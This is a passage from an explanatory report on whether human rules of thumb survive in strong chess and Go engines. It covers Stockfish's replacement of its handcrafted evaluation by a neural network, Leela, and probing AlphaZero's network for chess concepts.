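# Do human-describable heuristics survive as game engines grow stronger?

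## What counts as a heuristic, and what would it take for one to survive?

A game engine is a computer program that plays a board game or analyses its positions. The best chess and Go engines have for years been much stronger than any human. People play these games partly by calculation and partly by rules of thumb. In chess, these include keeping the king safe, putting a rook on an open file, and valuing a rook at five pawns. Programmers used to write such rules into their chess engines but have since removed them. Stockfish, the best-known engine, dropped its handwritten evaluation rules in version 16.1, and a neural network now evaluates positions. Some other strong engines never had such rules. It is unclear whether the networks have relearned the rules in some other form.

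*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) explained why a game is a good place to look for features with a human meaning inside a neural network. Researchers had already found such features in networks that process images and text. But those networks learned from data that people had made, image classifiers also learned categories that people had chosen, and none of them outperformed people. DeepMind's AlphaZero program, by contrast, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without seeing a human game, and it plays all three at a superhuman level.

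### How an engine chooses a move

Nearly every strong engine combines search with evaluation. Search examines possible moves and the replies to them, while an evaluation function scores a position without searching further. Search alone could in principle play perfectly by following every line to the end of the game, but chess has far too many lines for that, so the engine stops partway and uses the evaluation function's score as an estimate.

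Suppose White is choosing between two moves. After move A, Black has two replies, and the evaluation function scores the resulting positions +3 and −1 from White's side. After move B, the two replies lead to positions scored +0.5 and +0.4. Black will pick whichever reply is worse for White, so A is worth −1, B is worth +0.4, and White plays B. Stockfish repeats this comparison through many layers of moves, at millions of positions a second, and skips branches that cannot affect the choice.

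For decades people wrote the evaluation function themselves, as a weighted sum of named concepts. This is a handcrafted evaluation. A toy version would be

score = 9Q + 5R + 3(B + N) + P + 0.1M

where the letters stand for White's queens, rooks, bishops, knights, pawns and available moves, each minus Black's. Anyone can read off what such an engine values. Stockfish now has an NNUE in its place, a small neural network that is fast enough to keep up with the search. For version 19 the Stockfish team trained it on hundreds of billions of positions, using scores from a network that belongs to another engine, Leela Chess Zero.

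Leela, as players call it, is an open-source engine on AlphaZero's design. Its network is larger and slower than Stockfish's and has two outputs. The policy is a probability for each possible next move. The value is a forecast of the game's result. Monte Carlo tree search, the kind of search that both AlphaZero and Leela run, relies on both outputs. It grows a tree of positions a little at a time, and at each branching point it follows the move with the highest total of

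Q + c · p · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value found so far beneath that move, p is the policy's probability for it, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant. A move with a high policy probability gets visits early. The bonus shrinks as the visits add up, and the search then returns to the move only if its results are good. When time runs out, the engine normally plays the move with the most visits.

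AlphaZero's network learned only from games against itself (self-play), without being given opening theory, piece values or advice about kings. It began with random weights, so its first moves were more or less random. Training then shifted the policy toward the moves the search had favored and the value toward the games' actual results. The improved network played the next games, and the cycle repeated.

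McGrath and colleagues note that engines of this type reach superhuman strength while evaluating far fewer positions than brute-force engines do, though still many more than a person considers. Stockfish owes much of its strength to the size of its search, while Leela owes more to what its network has learned, so a heuristic could disappear from one and remain in the other.

### How much stronger than people

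Players measure strength in Elo, a rating scale on which the difference between two players predicts their expected score. If one player stands D points above another, that player's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

with a draw counting as half. Equal ratings give 50 per cent. A lead of 100 points gives 64 per cent, and a lead of 400 gives 91. Only differences mean anything, and only within a group of players who meet each other, directly or through common opponents.

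This makes it hard to rate engines and people on one scale. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists Magnus Carlsen as the top human in December 2026, at 2804. Stefan Pohl Computer Chess (2026), a site that tests engines against one another, lists Stockfish 19 at 3905. The site chose 3905 as a fixed anchor for its list, and it warns that engines can no longer be given realistic ratings on the human scale. If the two ratings were on the same scale, Carlsen would be expected to score about 0.2% of the points against Stockfish.

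Handicap games show the gap more clearly. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Nakamura lost a blitz match by 14 to 2 to a version of Leela that started each game a knight short. Leela also won by 9.5 to 4.5 when it started a rook short. Blitz gives each side only a few minutes for the game, which favors the machine, and Nakamura would presumably do better with hours to think. Even so, a master who starts a rook short normally loses to another master.

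Engines are also still improving. Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 Elo over version 18, and a 44-point lead gives it an expected score of about 56 per cent against the older version. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) compares the two designs in a variant of chess where the pieces behind the pawns start in shuffled order. It lists Stockfish 18 at 4093 and Leela at 4080, a difference well inside Leela's margin of error.

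### Heuristics and concepts

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that a person can state and apply without calculating every consequence. A concept is a property of a position that someone can define, such as king safety. A heuristic combines a concept with a rule for what to do about it.

In a simple endgame, White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on a4, f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a rook on c8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. White's a-pawn is a passed pawn: no black pawn is ahead of it on its own file or the next one, so no pawn can stop it from reaching the far side and becoming a queen. "Passed pawn" is a concept, which a few lines of code can check for regardless of either player's plans. "Put your rook behind your passed pawn" is a heuristic, which White can follow here by moving the rook to a1, without calculating any variations.

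If the black rook is on c2 instead of c8, the pawn is still passed, and by the heuristic White's rook still belongs on a1. But White can play the rook to d8, which is checkmate because Black's own pawns block the king's escape. The same concept applies in both positions, but the advice is wrong in the second. Players handle such exceptions by calculating when a line looks forced.

The ladder is a well-known example from Go. In a ladder, each of the attacker's moves leaves the fleeing stones one move from capture, so the chase zigzags across the board. The stones die if the chase reaches the edge and escape if it runs into a friendly stone. The concept is whether a friendly stone lies in the ladder's path, and the heuristic is not to run when there is none, since each stone added to a lost ladder is one more stone to lose.

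The distinction matters in practice because many tools for looking inside a network detect concepts. A researcher who finds that a network represents passed pawns still doesn't know whether or how that affects the engine's play.

### Five senses of survival

"Heuristics survive in strong engines" could mean at least five things, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

| Sense | What has to be true | How to check |
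|---|---|---|
| Readable | Someone can decode the concept from the network | Fit a linear probe, a simple regression from the network's internal activations to the concept |
| Used | The concept affects the output | Try steering: change the activations along the concept's direction and see whether the move or the value changes |
| Followed | The play obeys the rule | Collect positions where the rule applies and count how often the engine complies |
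| Sufficient | The rules account for the play | Predict the engine's moves or scores from the rules alone and measure what is left over |
| Learnable | People can learn the engine's own ideas | Teach players an idea taken from the engine and test them on new positions |

A heuristic that succeeds in one row may fail in the others. McGrath and colleagues state that their probes measure correlation, not causation, so a network may contain information that it doesn't use to choose its move. An engine may also follow a rule that isn't represented inside it, because its search repeatedly finds that breaking the rule loses.

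The rule "do not give up the queen for less" forbids trading the queen for a rook or a knight, since by the usual count a queen is worth nine pawns, a rook five and a knight three. A probe can easily detect whether a queen is present, but the network's input already shows this, so the probe finds nothing that the network had to work out. This is why the AlphaZero researchers compared probes on the inner layers with probes on the raw input. A more demanding probe would look for something like "the queen is about to be lost", which depends on how the pieces attack and defend one another.

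Whether engines follow the rule against giving up material depends on how it is worded. Suppose White has a king on g1, queen on e4 and rook on e1, and Black has a king on g8, rook on d8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. White moves the queen to e8 with check, Black has to take it with the rook, and White's rook takes back with checkmate. Any engine will find this sequence, which gives up a queen for a rook. A chess teacher would fairly reply that the rule was never about such cases, but if the exceptions are unstated, any counterexample can be explained away as an exception. A proper test has to fix the exceptions beforehand, for instance by leaving out every case in which the engine forces mate or regains the material within five moves.

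The rule fails the test of sufficiency because it would explain very little of an engine's play even if the engine obeyed it in every game. In most positions, neither side is offering or threatening a queen, and the rule doesn't help in choosing among thirty quiet moves.

A public challenge in 2026 shows how easily these senses can be confused. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a version of Leela that begins without its queen, while the opponent begins without one knight. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 blitz games against it on the server Lichess, at three minutes each plus a second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose official blitz rating is above 2700, won his match, 20 to 14. These results don't undermine the queen rule as a statement about what a queen is worth, because the organisers imposed the trade on Leela and it weakened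 the bot considerably. Leela performed at about 2582 on the official blitz scale, which is ordinary grandmaster level, and the organisers expect its results to get worse with every extra minute on the clock. It also tended to accept a draw by repetition while it was still far behind, as one would expect if its value output reflected the missing queen. The games do show that counting the pieces is a poor way to predict the winner when one side plays so much better than the other.

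Learnability concerns the other direction, what people can learn from the engine. Players already know the queen rule, but an engine might teach them more about its exceptions, the kinds of position in which giving up the queen is a good move. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports a broadly similar attempt, in which four leading grandmasters studied positions that illustrate concepts extracted from AlphaZero.

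### Persistence

What should one expect as engines improve? One answer is that human concepts will persist at any strength, because good abstractions belong to the game itself. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is a general version of this idea. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth divides it into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds the information that matters far away from it.
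- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of cognitive systems learn and use approximately the same summaries.

A gear, for example, contains a vast number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is all one needs to predict the rest of the gearbox.

Wentworth was writing about the physical world. In chess, "far away" might become "many moves later". The exact square of a bishop has usually stopped mattering after twenty moves, while a player who was a rook ahead is often still a rook ahead. That would give both people and engines a reason to keep track of material. The analogy is weakest on noise. Noise and chaos wipe out small details in physical systems, which is much of why short summaries work there. Nothing wipes out those details in chess, and a pawn one square further back can turn a win into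 a draw.

*Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's programme, cites AlphaZero's chess concepts in its favour but calls the evidence from neural networks mixed. Different image networks often develop similar features, but some features appear in only one network. In one set of experiments, networks with the same architecture, fed the same data in the same order, still learned different representations. The review also notes that systems may learn different subsets of a common stock of abstractions, so an engine could lack some human ideas, and have others that no human has, without refuting the hypothesis. It adds that these abstractions should be roughly discrete. A system that tracks a gear's speed and temperature separately is easier to understand than one that tracks only a weighted mixture of the two. Similarly, if an engine computed with a blend of king safety and mobility,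 probes for each concept would partly succeed even though the engine used neither on its own.

We would have more reason to think human-describable heuristics survive if probes kept finding human concepts in ever stronger engines, if steering experiments showed that those concepts affect the engines' output, and if engines with unrelated training learned the same concepts. Stockfish and Leela are a poor pair for that last comparison because Stockfish's network is trained on Leela's scores. Self-play networks trained separately from each other are much better.

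Critics of the hypothesis doubt that there is one right set of summaries to converge on. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues against the hypothesis and notes that much of its argument overlaps with an earlier post, which holds that abstractions depend on the observer. A chess player who can examine a few dozen positions and a program that can examine a hundred million are very different observers.

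### Dissolution

That difference is the main reason to expect the opposite outcome, in which heuristics no longer explain good play. People need rules because they can calculate so little. An engine has less need to compress, and as it improves, its play might come to depend on so many particulars that no description of it would be shorter than the calculation itself. A commentator could still say, perhaps correctly, that a move gains space or exposes the king. But the move would be good because the lines after it happen to work, and in the next position a move that fits the same description would lose. Tablebases are the extreme case, since they store the exact result of every position with few pieces but give no reasons for those results.

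If this is right, named concepts should explain a shrinking share of an engine's scores as the engine gets stronger, and the rest should be hard to summarize. Strong players who study the engine's choices should get no better at predicting the next one. An imperfect fit is weak evidence by itself. McGrath and colleagues found that their reconstructions of human concepts from AlphaZero's network tended to be incomplete, but many of the available definitions of those concepts come from engine code, where programmers had simplified them to make them quick to compute. A gap between such a definition and the network could mean that the network lacks the concept or has a better version of it. The trend across engines of different strength is better evidence than any single figure.

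### A curve

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, conjectured that as models get stronger, they become harder to interpret, then easier, then harder again. Evan Hubinger described the conjecture in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019). Very simple models, such as linear regressions, are easy to read. Larger ones are messier, which Olah attributes to a lack of capacity to express the concepts they need, so they use confused versions instead. With more capacity, the concepts become crisper. Olah had found InceptionV1, an image classifier, easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. This improvement should continue until about human level, after which models use concepts that are "still crisp but now quite alien". Hubinger thought the final decline comes from having an unaided human as the reader, and that people with AI assistance might avoid it.

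In the comments, Olah called the summary accurate, and a reader asked where AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, would fall on the graph. Olah replied with what was only "wild speculation" that the program probably had abstractions human players lack, and hoped that people could understand them with effort. On this reading, the ideas on the downward slope are very useful to anyone who masters them but take more and more work to master.

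In a later review of *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Daniel Filan found the evidence for the curve thin. Image classifiers appear to have near-human concepts, Filan wrote, but it is hard to reason confidently about those concepts without knowing how a network builds them. Simple concepts can also be hard to find. People easily grasp each other's concepts, yet neuroscientists still cannot recover them all from the wiring of a brain. Filan knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from looking inside an AI program, though Go players had changed their corner openings after watching such programs play. The review predates the grandmaster study with AlphaZero, in which researchers tried to get chess knowledge by looking inside the program.

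Testing the conjecture requires engines of many strengths. If it is right, probes for human concepts should do better as engines approach human level and worse beyond it. New concepts should replace the human ones, and these should be compact, used by the network in many positions, and learnable by strong players, though with more effort as the engine gets stronger. Teaching experiments are therefore important, because if heuristics disappear without being replaced, there will be nothing compact to teach.

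It is also hard to tell how strong a given network is, because Olah's graph is about models, whereas an engine's Elo measures network and search together. AlphaZero is superhuman with tree search, but its network is weaker alone. Stockfish's small network would be weaker still without search, although the complete engine is about as strong as Leela. An engine can therefore be far beyond human level while its network sits near the middle of Olah's graph, or even left of the middle. Human-looking concepts in such a network would be unsurprising on any of these views. A fair test would rate the networks without search, or hold the search fixed and compare networks from successive stages of one training run.

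## Why did chess programmers write human rules into engines and later remove them?

In 1950, when Claude Shannon described how a computer might play chess, human chess knowledge was the only source for an evaluation function. Shannon proposed combining rough judgments about the pieces, the pawn formation and mobility. Cafiero (2026), in *Chess*, quotes Shannon's warning that "probably any chess principle can be contradicted by particular counterexamples". An engine can still use such principles because its search plays out many of the counterexamples and corrects for them. Marsland and Björnsson note that programs with only elementary chess knowledge could play reasonably well once they searched extensively.

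### Named terms and tuned weights

Stockfish's source code from 2022 contains the last version of its handcrafted evaluation. The code adds up several dozen bonuses and penalties for White and subtracts the same items for Black. Almost every item has one weight for the middlegame and another for the endgame. A pawn in the endgame is worth about 200 of the units used for these weights.

| Term | What the code counted | Example (middlegame / endgame) |
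|---|---|---|
| Mobility | Squares a piece attacks, leaving out those that enemy pawns guard | Rook with 12 squares: 57 / 165 |
| King safety | Enemy pieces aimed at the king, possible checks, weak squares nearby | Danger total of 2,000: −976 / −125 |
| Threats | Attacks on enemy pieces, especially poorly defended ones | Safe pawn attacking a piece: 167 / 99 |
| Passed pawns | How far the pawn has come, whether its path is clear, where the kings are | Pawn on the seventh rank, before adjustments: 284 / 269 |
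| Space | Safe central squares on a player's own side of the board | Middlegame only |

Material was the largest term, and it included a small value for each piece's square. Users could print the full list of terms for any position. Sobczyk (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957*, gives an example where Black is a pawn ahead and the other pieces are equal in number. The material term is −0.73 pawns for the middlegame and −1.55 for the endgame, so the same extra pawn and piece placement counted about twice as much in the endgame.

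To score king safety, the code first added up danger points, such as 183 for each weak square around the king, and subtracted 873 if the attacker had no queen. It then squared the total and divided by 4,096 to get the middlegame penalty. Doubling the danger from 1,000 to 2,000 therefore raised the penalty from 244 to 976, which fits the usual teaching that one attacker does little harm but several together are deadly.

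To get a single score, the engine blended the two sets of weights:

score = p · M + (1 − p) · s · E

M and E are the middlegame and endgame totals. The fraction p is 1 when nearly all the pieces are on the board and falls to 0 as players exchange them. The factor s shrinks the endgame score in types of ending that are hard to win. If s is 1, a rook with 12 squares is worth 0.5 × 57 + 0.5 × 165 = 111 halfway through the exchanges.

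Developers chose the concepts but set their numerical values largely through test games. Stockfish's developers use Fishtest, which plays thousands of games between versions with and without a proposed change, on computers lent by volunteers. For version 15, they tested nearly 13,000 changes of all kinds and kept about 200. Comments in the 2022 source code list how much some king-safety terms added to Stockfish's strength: about 24 Elo for reducing the estimated danger when the attacker has no queen, about 15 for weak squares, and half a point each for several others.

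### A rook endgame scored by hand

The passed-pawn endgame from the previous section shows how these rules compete. White has a rook on d1 and the passed pawn on a4, Black has a rook on c8, and each king stands behind three pawns. With only two rooks left, p is 0, so only the endgame weights count. Here s is 1.

White's rook on d1 earns 165 points for attacking 12 countable squares and another 26 because the d-file has no pawns on it. The passed pawn earns 80 points: 50 for reaching the fourth rank, a net 16 for the distances of the two kings, and 14 because the next square is free, although Black's rook guards the square where the pawn would become a queen.

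Stockfish's programmers had also written in the rule that favors putting the rook on a1, behind the pawn. The rule gives the pawn an extra bonus, which is 10 on the fourth rank. But only 8 squares count for the rook on a1, and White's own pawn is on its file.

| Endgame score | Rook on d1 | Rook on a1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rook mobility | 165 | 133 |
| Open file | 26 | 0 |
| Passed pawn | 80 | 90 |
| Total | 271 | 223 |

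Black's rook gets 165 + 26 = 191 in both cases. Apart from the small values for squares, the remaining terms cancel out or are the same for both placements, so d1 scores 48 units more than a1, about a quarter of a pawn. The bonus for the rook behind the pawn grows as the pawn advances. With the pawn on a6, the bonus is 60 and the rook on a1 has 10 squares, so a1 scores 22 units more than d1.

A player who knows three rules for rooks (put the rook behind the passed pawn, put it on an open file, keep it active) still has to decide which matters most. Programmers settled this by giving each rule a fixed value in the handcrafted evaluation, and search could override those values if a line turned out badly.

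### A network takes over

The replacement was NNUE, a neural network from shogi that the Stockfish team added to the engine on 6 August 2020. The name stands for "efficiently updatable neural network", with the letters reversed. Its inputs recorded which piece stood where. Each active input added a set of learned numbers to a running total, and a few small layers turned the total into a score. A knight move switched one input off and another on, so the engine could update the total instead of recomputing it.

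The developers then played the two evaluations against each other in 60,000 fast games. The network version won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a lead of about 93 Elo. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, a history of the project, the network roughly halved the speed of the search, but its scores were good enough to more than make up for that. The gap then widened, and by 2023 a developer who preferred the old evaluation put it at roughly 200 Elo.

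For almost three years, Stockfish kept both its handwritten rules and a neural network. A patch in August 2020 restricted the network to positions where material was fairly balanced and used the handwritten rules elsewhere, since they were faster. The Chess Programming Wiki reports a gain of about 20 Elo from this change. By 2022, if the handwritten rules returned a score below 297 units, roughly a pawn and a half, the engine discarded it and ran the network. According to a comment in the source code, choosing between the two added about 10 Elo.

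Stockfish's developers deleted its handwritten evaluation in July 2023. They explained the decision in a commit message (the note that accompanies a code change), which Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces. The old evaluation made up roughly 25% of the engine's code. They had kept it unchanged since version 12, partly in the hope that it would suggest new inputs for the network or ideas for the search, but this "did not materialize". They still thought it was probably the best of its class, but they now used it only to score positions that a large material advantage had nearly decided, and saw little reason to keep maintaining it.

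In three matches of 100,000 games each, they found that the version without the old code was 2.35, 1.74 and 1.70 Elo weaker. It scored 49.7 per cent in the first match. The value of having the rules available had fallen from about 20 Elo to about 10 and then to about 2. These figures come from different tests, so only the downward trend means much.

Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without the handcrafted evaluation rules, although Chess Programming Wiki's *Stockfish* dates their removal to version 16, which came out on 30 June 2023. Soszynski (2023), in the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, dates the deletion to 11 July, after version 16 came out. The official notes for 16.1 mention the removal, while those for version 16 do not.

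A user in the same thread, Eduard, built two copies of Stockfish with identical search, one with the hybrid evaluation and one with the network alone. In one test position, White is a bishop and two pawns down but has a knight and heavy pieces near Black's king. After 38 seconds and 234 million positions, the hybrid chose to capture a knight on the far side of the board and rated White as losing by 2.85. The network version took 3 seconds and 18 million positions to choose a rook move toward the king, and rated the game as equal. Eduard chose the position, so the result doesn't establish how the two versions compare on average. It does show that the hybrid could go wrong by using the handwritten rules when one side had a large material deficit, even if an attack made up for it.

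Stockfish 16.1 replaced the last of the old rules with a second, smaller network that quickly scored easily decided positions. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, removed that network too because it had underperformed in some of those positions.

Even the unit of Stockfish's score is no longer based on a rule of thumb. A score of +1 used to mean an advantage of one pawn. Since version 15.1, it has meant a 50 per cent chance of winning against an equal opponent.

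### Does deeper search make knowledge unnecessary?

Faster computers, more than better networks, may have made the rules redundant. In *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997) explain why programmers trade knowledge against search. A program with perfect knowledge would not need to search, and one that could search to the end of the game would not need heuristics, but neither is feasible in an interesting game. They supported this account with experiments in chess, Othello and checkers.

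In Othello and checkers, each extra level of search added less strength as programs searched deeper. Chess looked like an exception, because earlier experiments had found that each extra level added about the same amount. *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) gives the usual figure: a program that looked ahead by one more move by one side scored roughly 80 per cent against an otherwise identical program, an advantage of about 240 Elo. Junghanns and Schaeffer argued that the chess results were misleading and came from properties of chess and of chess programs.

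If returns from search diminish, better knowledge should keep some of its value however fast the computer is. Stockfish's tests from August 2020 support this. The first match gave each side 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move, on one processor thread. The second doubled the time and used eight threads, allowing up to sixteen times as much computation, but the network's lead fell only from 93 Elo to 89.

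Better search improved the old evaluation's results. In *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, Ben Krik estimated that Stockfish 16 with its network removed was 30 to 40 Elo stronger at blitz than the last version before NNUE. The developers had frozen the handwritten rules between those versions, so most of that gain presumably came from search. Replacing the rules with the network had immediately added more than twice as much. The handcrafted evaluation was therefore removed mainly because a better evaluation replaced it. Search depth may explain part of the last 2 Elo, which the developers expected to matter even less with more thinking time.

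### What people still write

Stockfish's search still depends on rules that people devise and test. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) lists the standard enhancements to game-playing programs, including reordering moves, extending some lines and reducing others. In a typical reduction, the engine sorts the moves by how promising they look, then searches the first few to full depth and the rest less deeply. If one of the later moves scores surprisingly well, the engine searches it again to full depth.

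Another common rule makes the engine stop searching a line if the player to move could skip a turn and still be far ahead. The rule relies on the assumption that a real move would be at least as good as passing. This fails in positions where every legal move does harm, which occur mostly in endgames, so programmers switch the rule off when a player has only a king and pawns left.

Both of these are heuristics, since a person can state them and they save calculation. But they guide where the engine searches, whereas "keep the king safe" describes what makes a position good. Some newer rules adapt during the search. For example, Stockfish 18 uses a technique called correction history to adjust its evaluations according to patterns it finds while searching.

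People also choose the network's inputs, and human concepts have returned there. In November 2025 the developers added "threat inputs". In simplified terms, each one represents a pair of pieces where the second stands on a square that the first attacks (sscg13, 2025, *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949*). The work took over half a year and built on code from several other engines. The new inputs gained about 14 Elo in one test at a longer time limit and first appeared in version 18.

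The old evaluation also scored threats, with weights such as 167 for a safe pawn attacking a piece. The new inputs have no such weights. An input can indicate that a rook attacks a knight, but training determines whether that matters and how much. In this report's terms, the developers gave the network a concept without the heuristic.

They have been revising the list ever since. In *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726*, sscg13 (2026) removed the inputs for pieces attacking a king, which saved 13 megabytes, and the new version passed tests designed to catch a loss of strength. Later that month, the remaining threat inputs involving kings were also removed (Esparza, 2026, *Dev Builds » 20260218-0458*). A direct attack on the enemy king is a check, and the handcrafted evaluation never scored positions with a king in check. If the same holds for the network, these inputs added almost nothing. King safety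 can still matter to the network, because it depends much more on the squares around the king than on direct attacks, and the network still receives the positions of all the pieces.

During the same months, anematode (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260402-1832*, added inputs for pawns that block each other head-on, and version 19 has further inputs for pairs of pawns. Shannon's 1950 list included pawn structure.

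### The users who wanted the rules back

Some users objected to the deletion in the 2023 thread. The most persistent was amchess, the developer of the Stockfish derivative ShashChess, who argued that the handcrafted evaluation was weaker than the network but still better than any human. Its dozen or so terms corresponded to the elements of strategy in traditional chess books, amchess argued, whereas the network was a black box with thousands of unknown factors. amchess added that trainers could switch terms off to imitate a weaker player, and students could compare the two evaluations to see how far human principles reach and where something "inhuman" begins. According to amchess, many grandmasters found the comparison useful.

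In *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, a forum member called syzygy (2023) defended the maintainers' decision to delete the handcrafted evaluation. syzygy called it a judgment call and pointed to the amount of code that someone would have to maintain. Anyone who wanted the rules could still use the old versions or maintain a separate branch from their source code, and standard Stockfish had never let users adjust the weights. syzygy also doubted that the handcrafted evaluation had ever produced human-like play. If the network played better by violating old strategic principles, syzygy argued, students would benefit and could "start rewriting the text books".

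The old printout fully explained a score, and nobody has an equally complete explanation of the network's score. But the printout never fully explained a move, because the move also depended on everything the search had found. When the two evaluations disagreed, the handwritten one was usually worse, so the comparison amchess wanted is still valuable. A large disagreement marks a position where the handwritten rules leave out something important, although it doesn't show what is missing.

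### Unneeded as code, or absent from the network?

amchess and syzygy both took it that the network might break with traditional principles. The deletion is no evidence of that. It shows that Stockfish no longer needs handwritten rules next to its network, which could be true because the network ignores what the rules described or because it has learned the same things in more accurate form.

The history of its training makes the second explanation plausible. The first networks learned to predict the scores that a moderately deep search gave to millions of positions. Stockfish's evaluation was still handcrafted then, so if the scores came from Stockfish, human rules indirectly shaped those networks. Newer networks learn from the scores of Leela, which never had such rules. If they respond to exposed kings, it's because exposed kings help predict Leela's scores.

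Some of the old knowledge, such as piece values, can be recovered from a network's outputs. Sobczyk's 2021 patch also estimates how much each piece contributes to the network's evaluation by comparing the evaluation with and without that piece. The resulting value for a rook depends on the position, whereas textbooks value every rook at five pawns. But the method uses only the output, so it works on any evaluation function and can't show whether the network represents king safety or passed pawns. Finding that out requires probing the network's internal activations.

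A network can also lack a rule. In the variant of chess with a shuffled starting position, a bishop may begin in a corner, shut in by its own pawn, which can't happen at the start of a normal game. The 2022 network evidently scored such positions wrongly, because the developers corrected its score by hand, subtracting 150 units for each such bishop. For version 15.1, they added positions from the variant to the training data, and the engine's largest gains in strength came in that variant.

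## Which human concepts did AlphaZero learn from self-play, and when?

Stockfish's first networks may have absorbed human rules from the handcrafted scores in their training data. AlphaZero had no such source, so any human concepts it learned must have come from self-play. McGrath and colleagues looked for such concepts in every layer of its network and at many points in its training. The team was mostly from DeepMind and Google Brain and included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion. Researchers have since run similar tests on other strong networks.

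The team studied the network alone, without its search. It has 20 layers, and each one adds something to what it receives:

z(d + 1) = z(d) + f(z(d))

Here z(d) is the activations at layer d, the list of numbers that represents the position at that stage, and f is the calculation that the layer performs. The list z(0) encodes the board, and the network computes both its policy and value outputs from z(20). Each layer in between has 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 in all, and nobody assigns a meaning to any of them.

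### How a linear probe works

A linear probe tries to predict a concept from these numbers with a weighted sum:

g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b

To fit the probe, the researchers compute the concept's true value, c, for a large set of positions. They then look for the weights that make the following total as small as possible:

average of (g(z) − c)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

The first part penalizes wrong predictions. The second penalizes large weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero, which is why McGrath and colleagues call the probe sparse. Without that penalty, a probe with 16,384 weights could fit accidental patterns in its training positions. The constant λ sets the penalty's strength, and the team chose the value that gave the best predictions on positions not used for fitting. AlphaZero's own weights stay fixed throughout. For yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the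 player to move is in check, the probe converts the sum into a probability.

Some of the concepts came from the handcrafted evaluation of Stockfish 8, an older relative of the code in the previous section. They include material, mobility, king safety, threats, space and the total score. The team wrote another 116, which check, for example, whether a player still has both bishops, whether the player to move can capture the enemy queen, whether the opponent is threatening checkmate in one move, or whether a pawn is pinned to its king because it shields the king from an attack.

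The positions came from 100,000 random games in ChessBase's archive. After removing duplicates, the team fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions and scored it on 30,000 others. For yes-or-no concepts, the team used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, which left only 50,363 training positions for the rarest concept. Without balancing, a probe that always output "not in check" would look accurate, since the king is not in check in most positions.

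One drawback of using human games is that several advantages often occur together in them. For example, the side with the more active pieces is often also ahead in material, so a probe for mobility could get part of its score by detecting material. Good results on human positions also may not carry over to the stranger positions that AlphaZero may reach in self-play.

### Scoring the probes

For concepts with a numerical value, the researchers scored each probe by r²:

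r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

Suppose a probe for king safety gives these results in four invented positions:

| Position | True score | Probe's prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | −2 | 1 |
| B | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The true scores average 0, so their squared distances from the average add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. The squared errors add up to 5, so r² is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. r² is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always predicts the average.

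An r² of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained. The typical error is the square root of that quarter, or half the typical distance from the average. If Stockfish's scores typically lie two pawns from their average, the probe's predictions are typically off by one pawn. For yes-or-no concepts, the team rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and 90 per cent correct scores 0.8.

A high score might come from the probe itself or from a concept that is obvious on the board, so the team ran three controls. It fitted probes to the raw board, to the activations of an untrained network, and to random labels in place of the real concept. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of similar work on language models, explains that probes can extract a lot of information even from random networks and can memorize their training examples, although linear probes are less prone to memorizing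 than complex ones. In the AlphaZero study, probes for random labels scored zero everywhere. Many real concepts scored low on both the raw board and the untrained network, so for these concepts the later gains came from what the network had learned.

The board already determines whether a king is exposed or a pawn is pinned, so the network's layers can only change how that information is represented. When a probe fails on the raw board but succeeds at layer 10, the first ten layers have done most of the computation needed to detect the concept, and a weighted sum of layer 10's activations can do the rest.

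### The order of learning

The researchers fitted a separate probe for each concept at each layer and each stage of training. Each training step adjusted the network's weights once, using 4,096 positions, and the full run lasted a million steps. In many cases the probes scored low until about step 32,000. After that, their scores rose steeply through the early layers and usually levelled off by about layer 10. The probe for Stockfish's total score passed an r² of 0.75 at 64,000 steps and then reached a plateau.

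AlphaZero's agreement with Stockfish 8's total score is weaker evidence that it learned human concepts than agreement on something much more specific, such as whether a pawn is pinned. The total score is a fairly good guide to who will win, and AlphaZero trains its network to predict who will win. Two good predictions of the same result will largely agree even if they have nothing else in common.

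To find out how the concepts relate to the network's output, the team also tried to predict AlphaZero's value from the concepts:

v = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1, a certain loss, and +1, a certain win. In the simplest version, the concepts were the differences in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. If the weight was 0.2 for a pawn and 1.0 for a rook, an extra pawn would give a forecast of 0.20, an extra rook 0.76 and two extra rooks 0.96. Dividing the rook's weight by the pawn's gives the rook's familiar value of five pawns.

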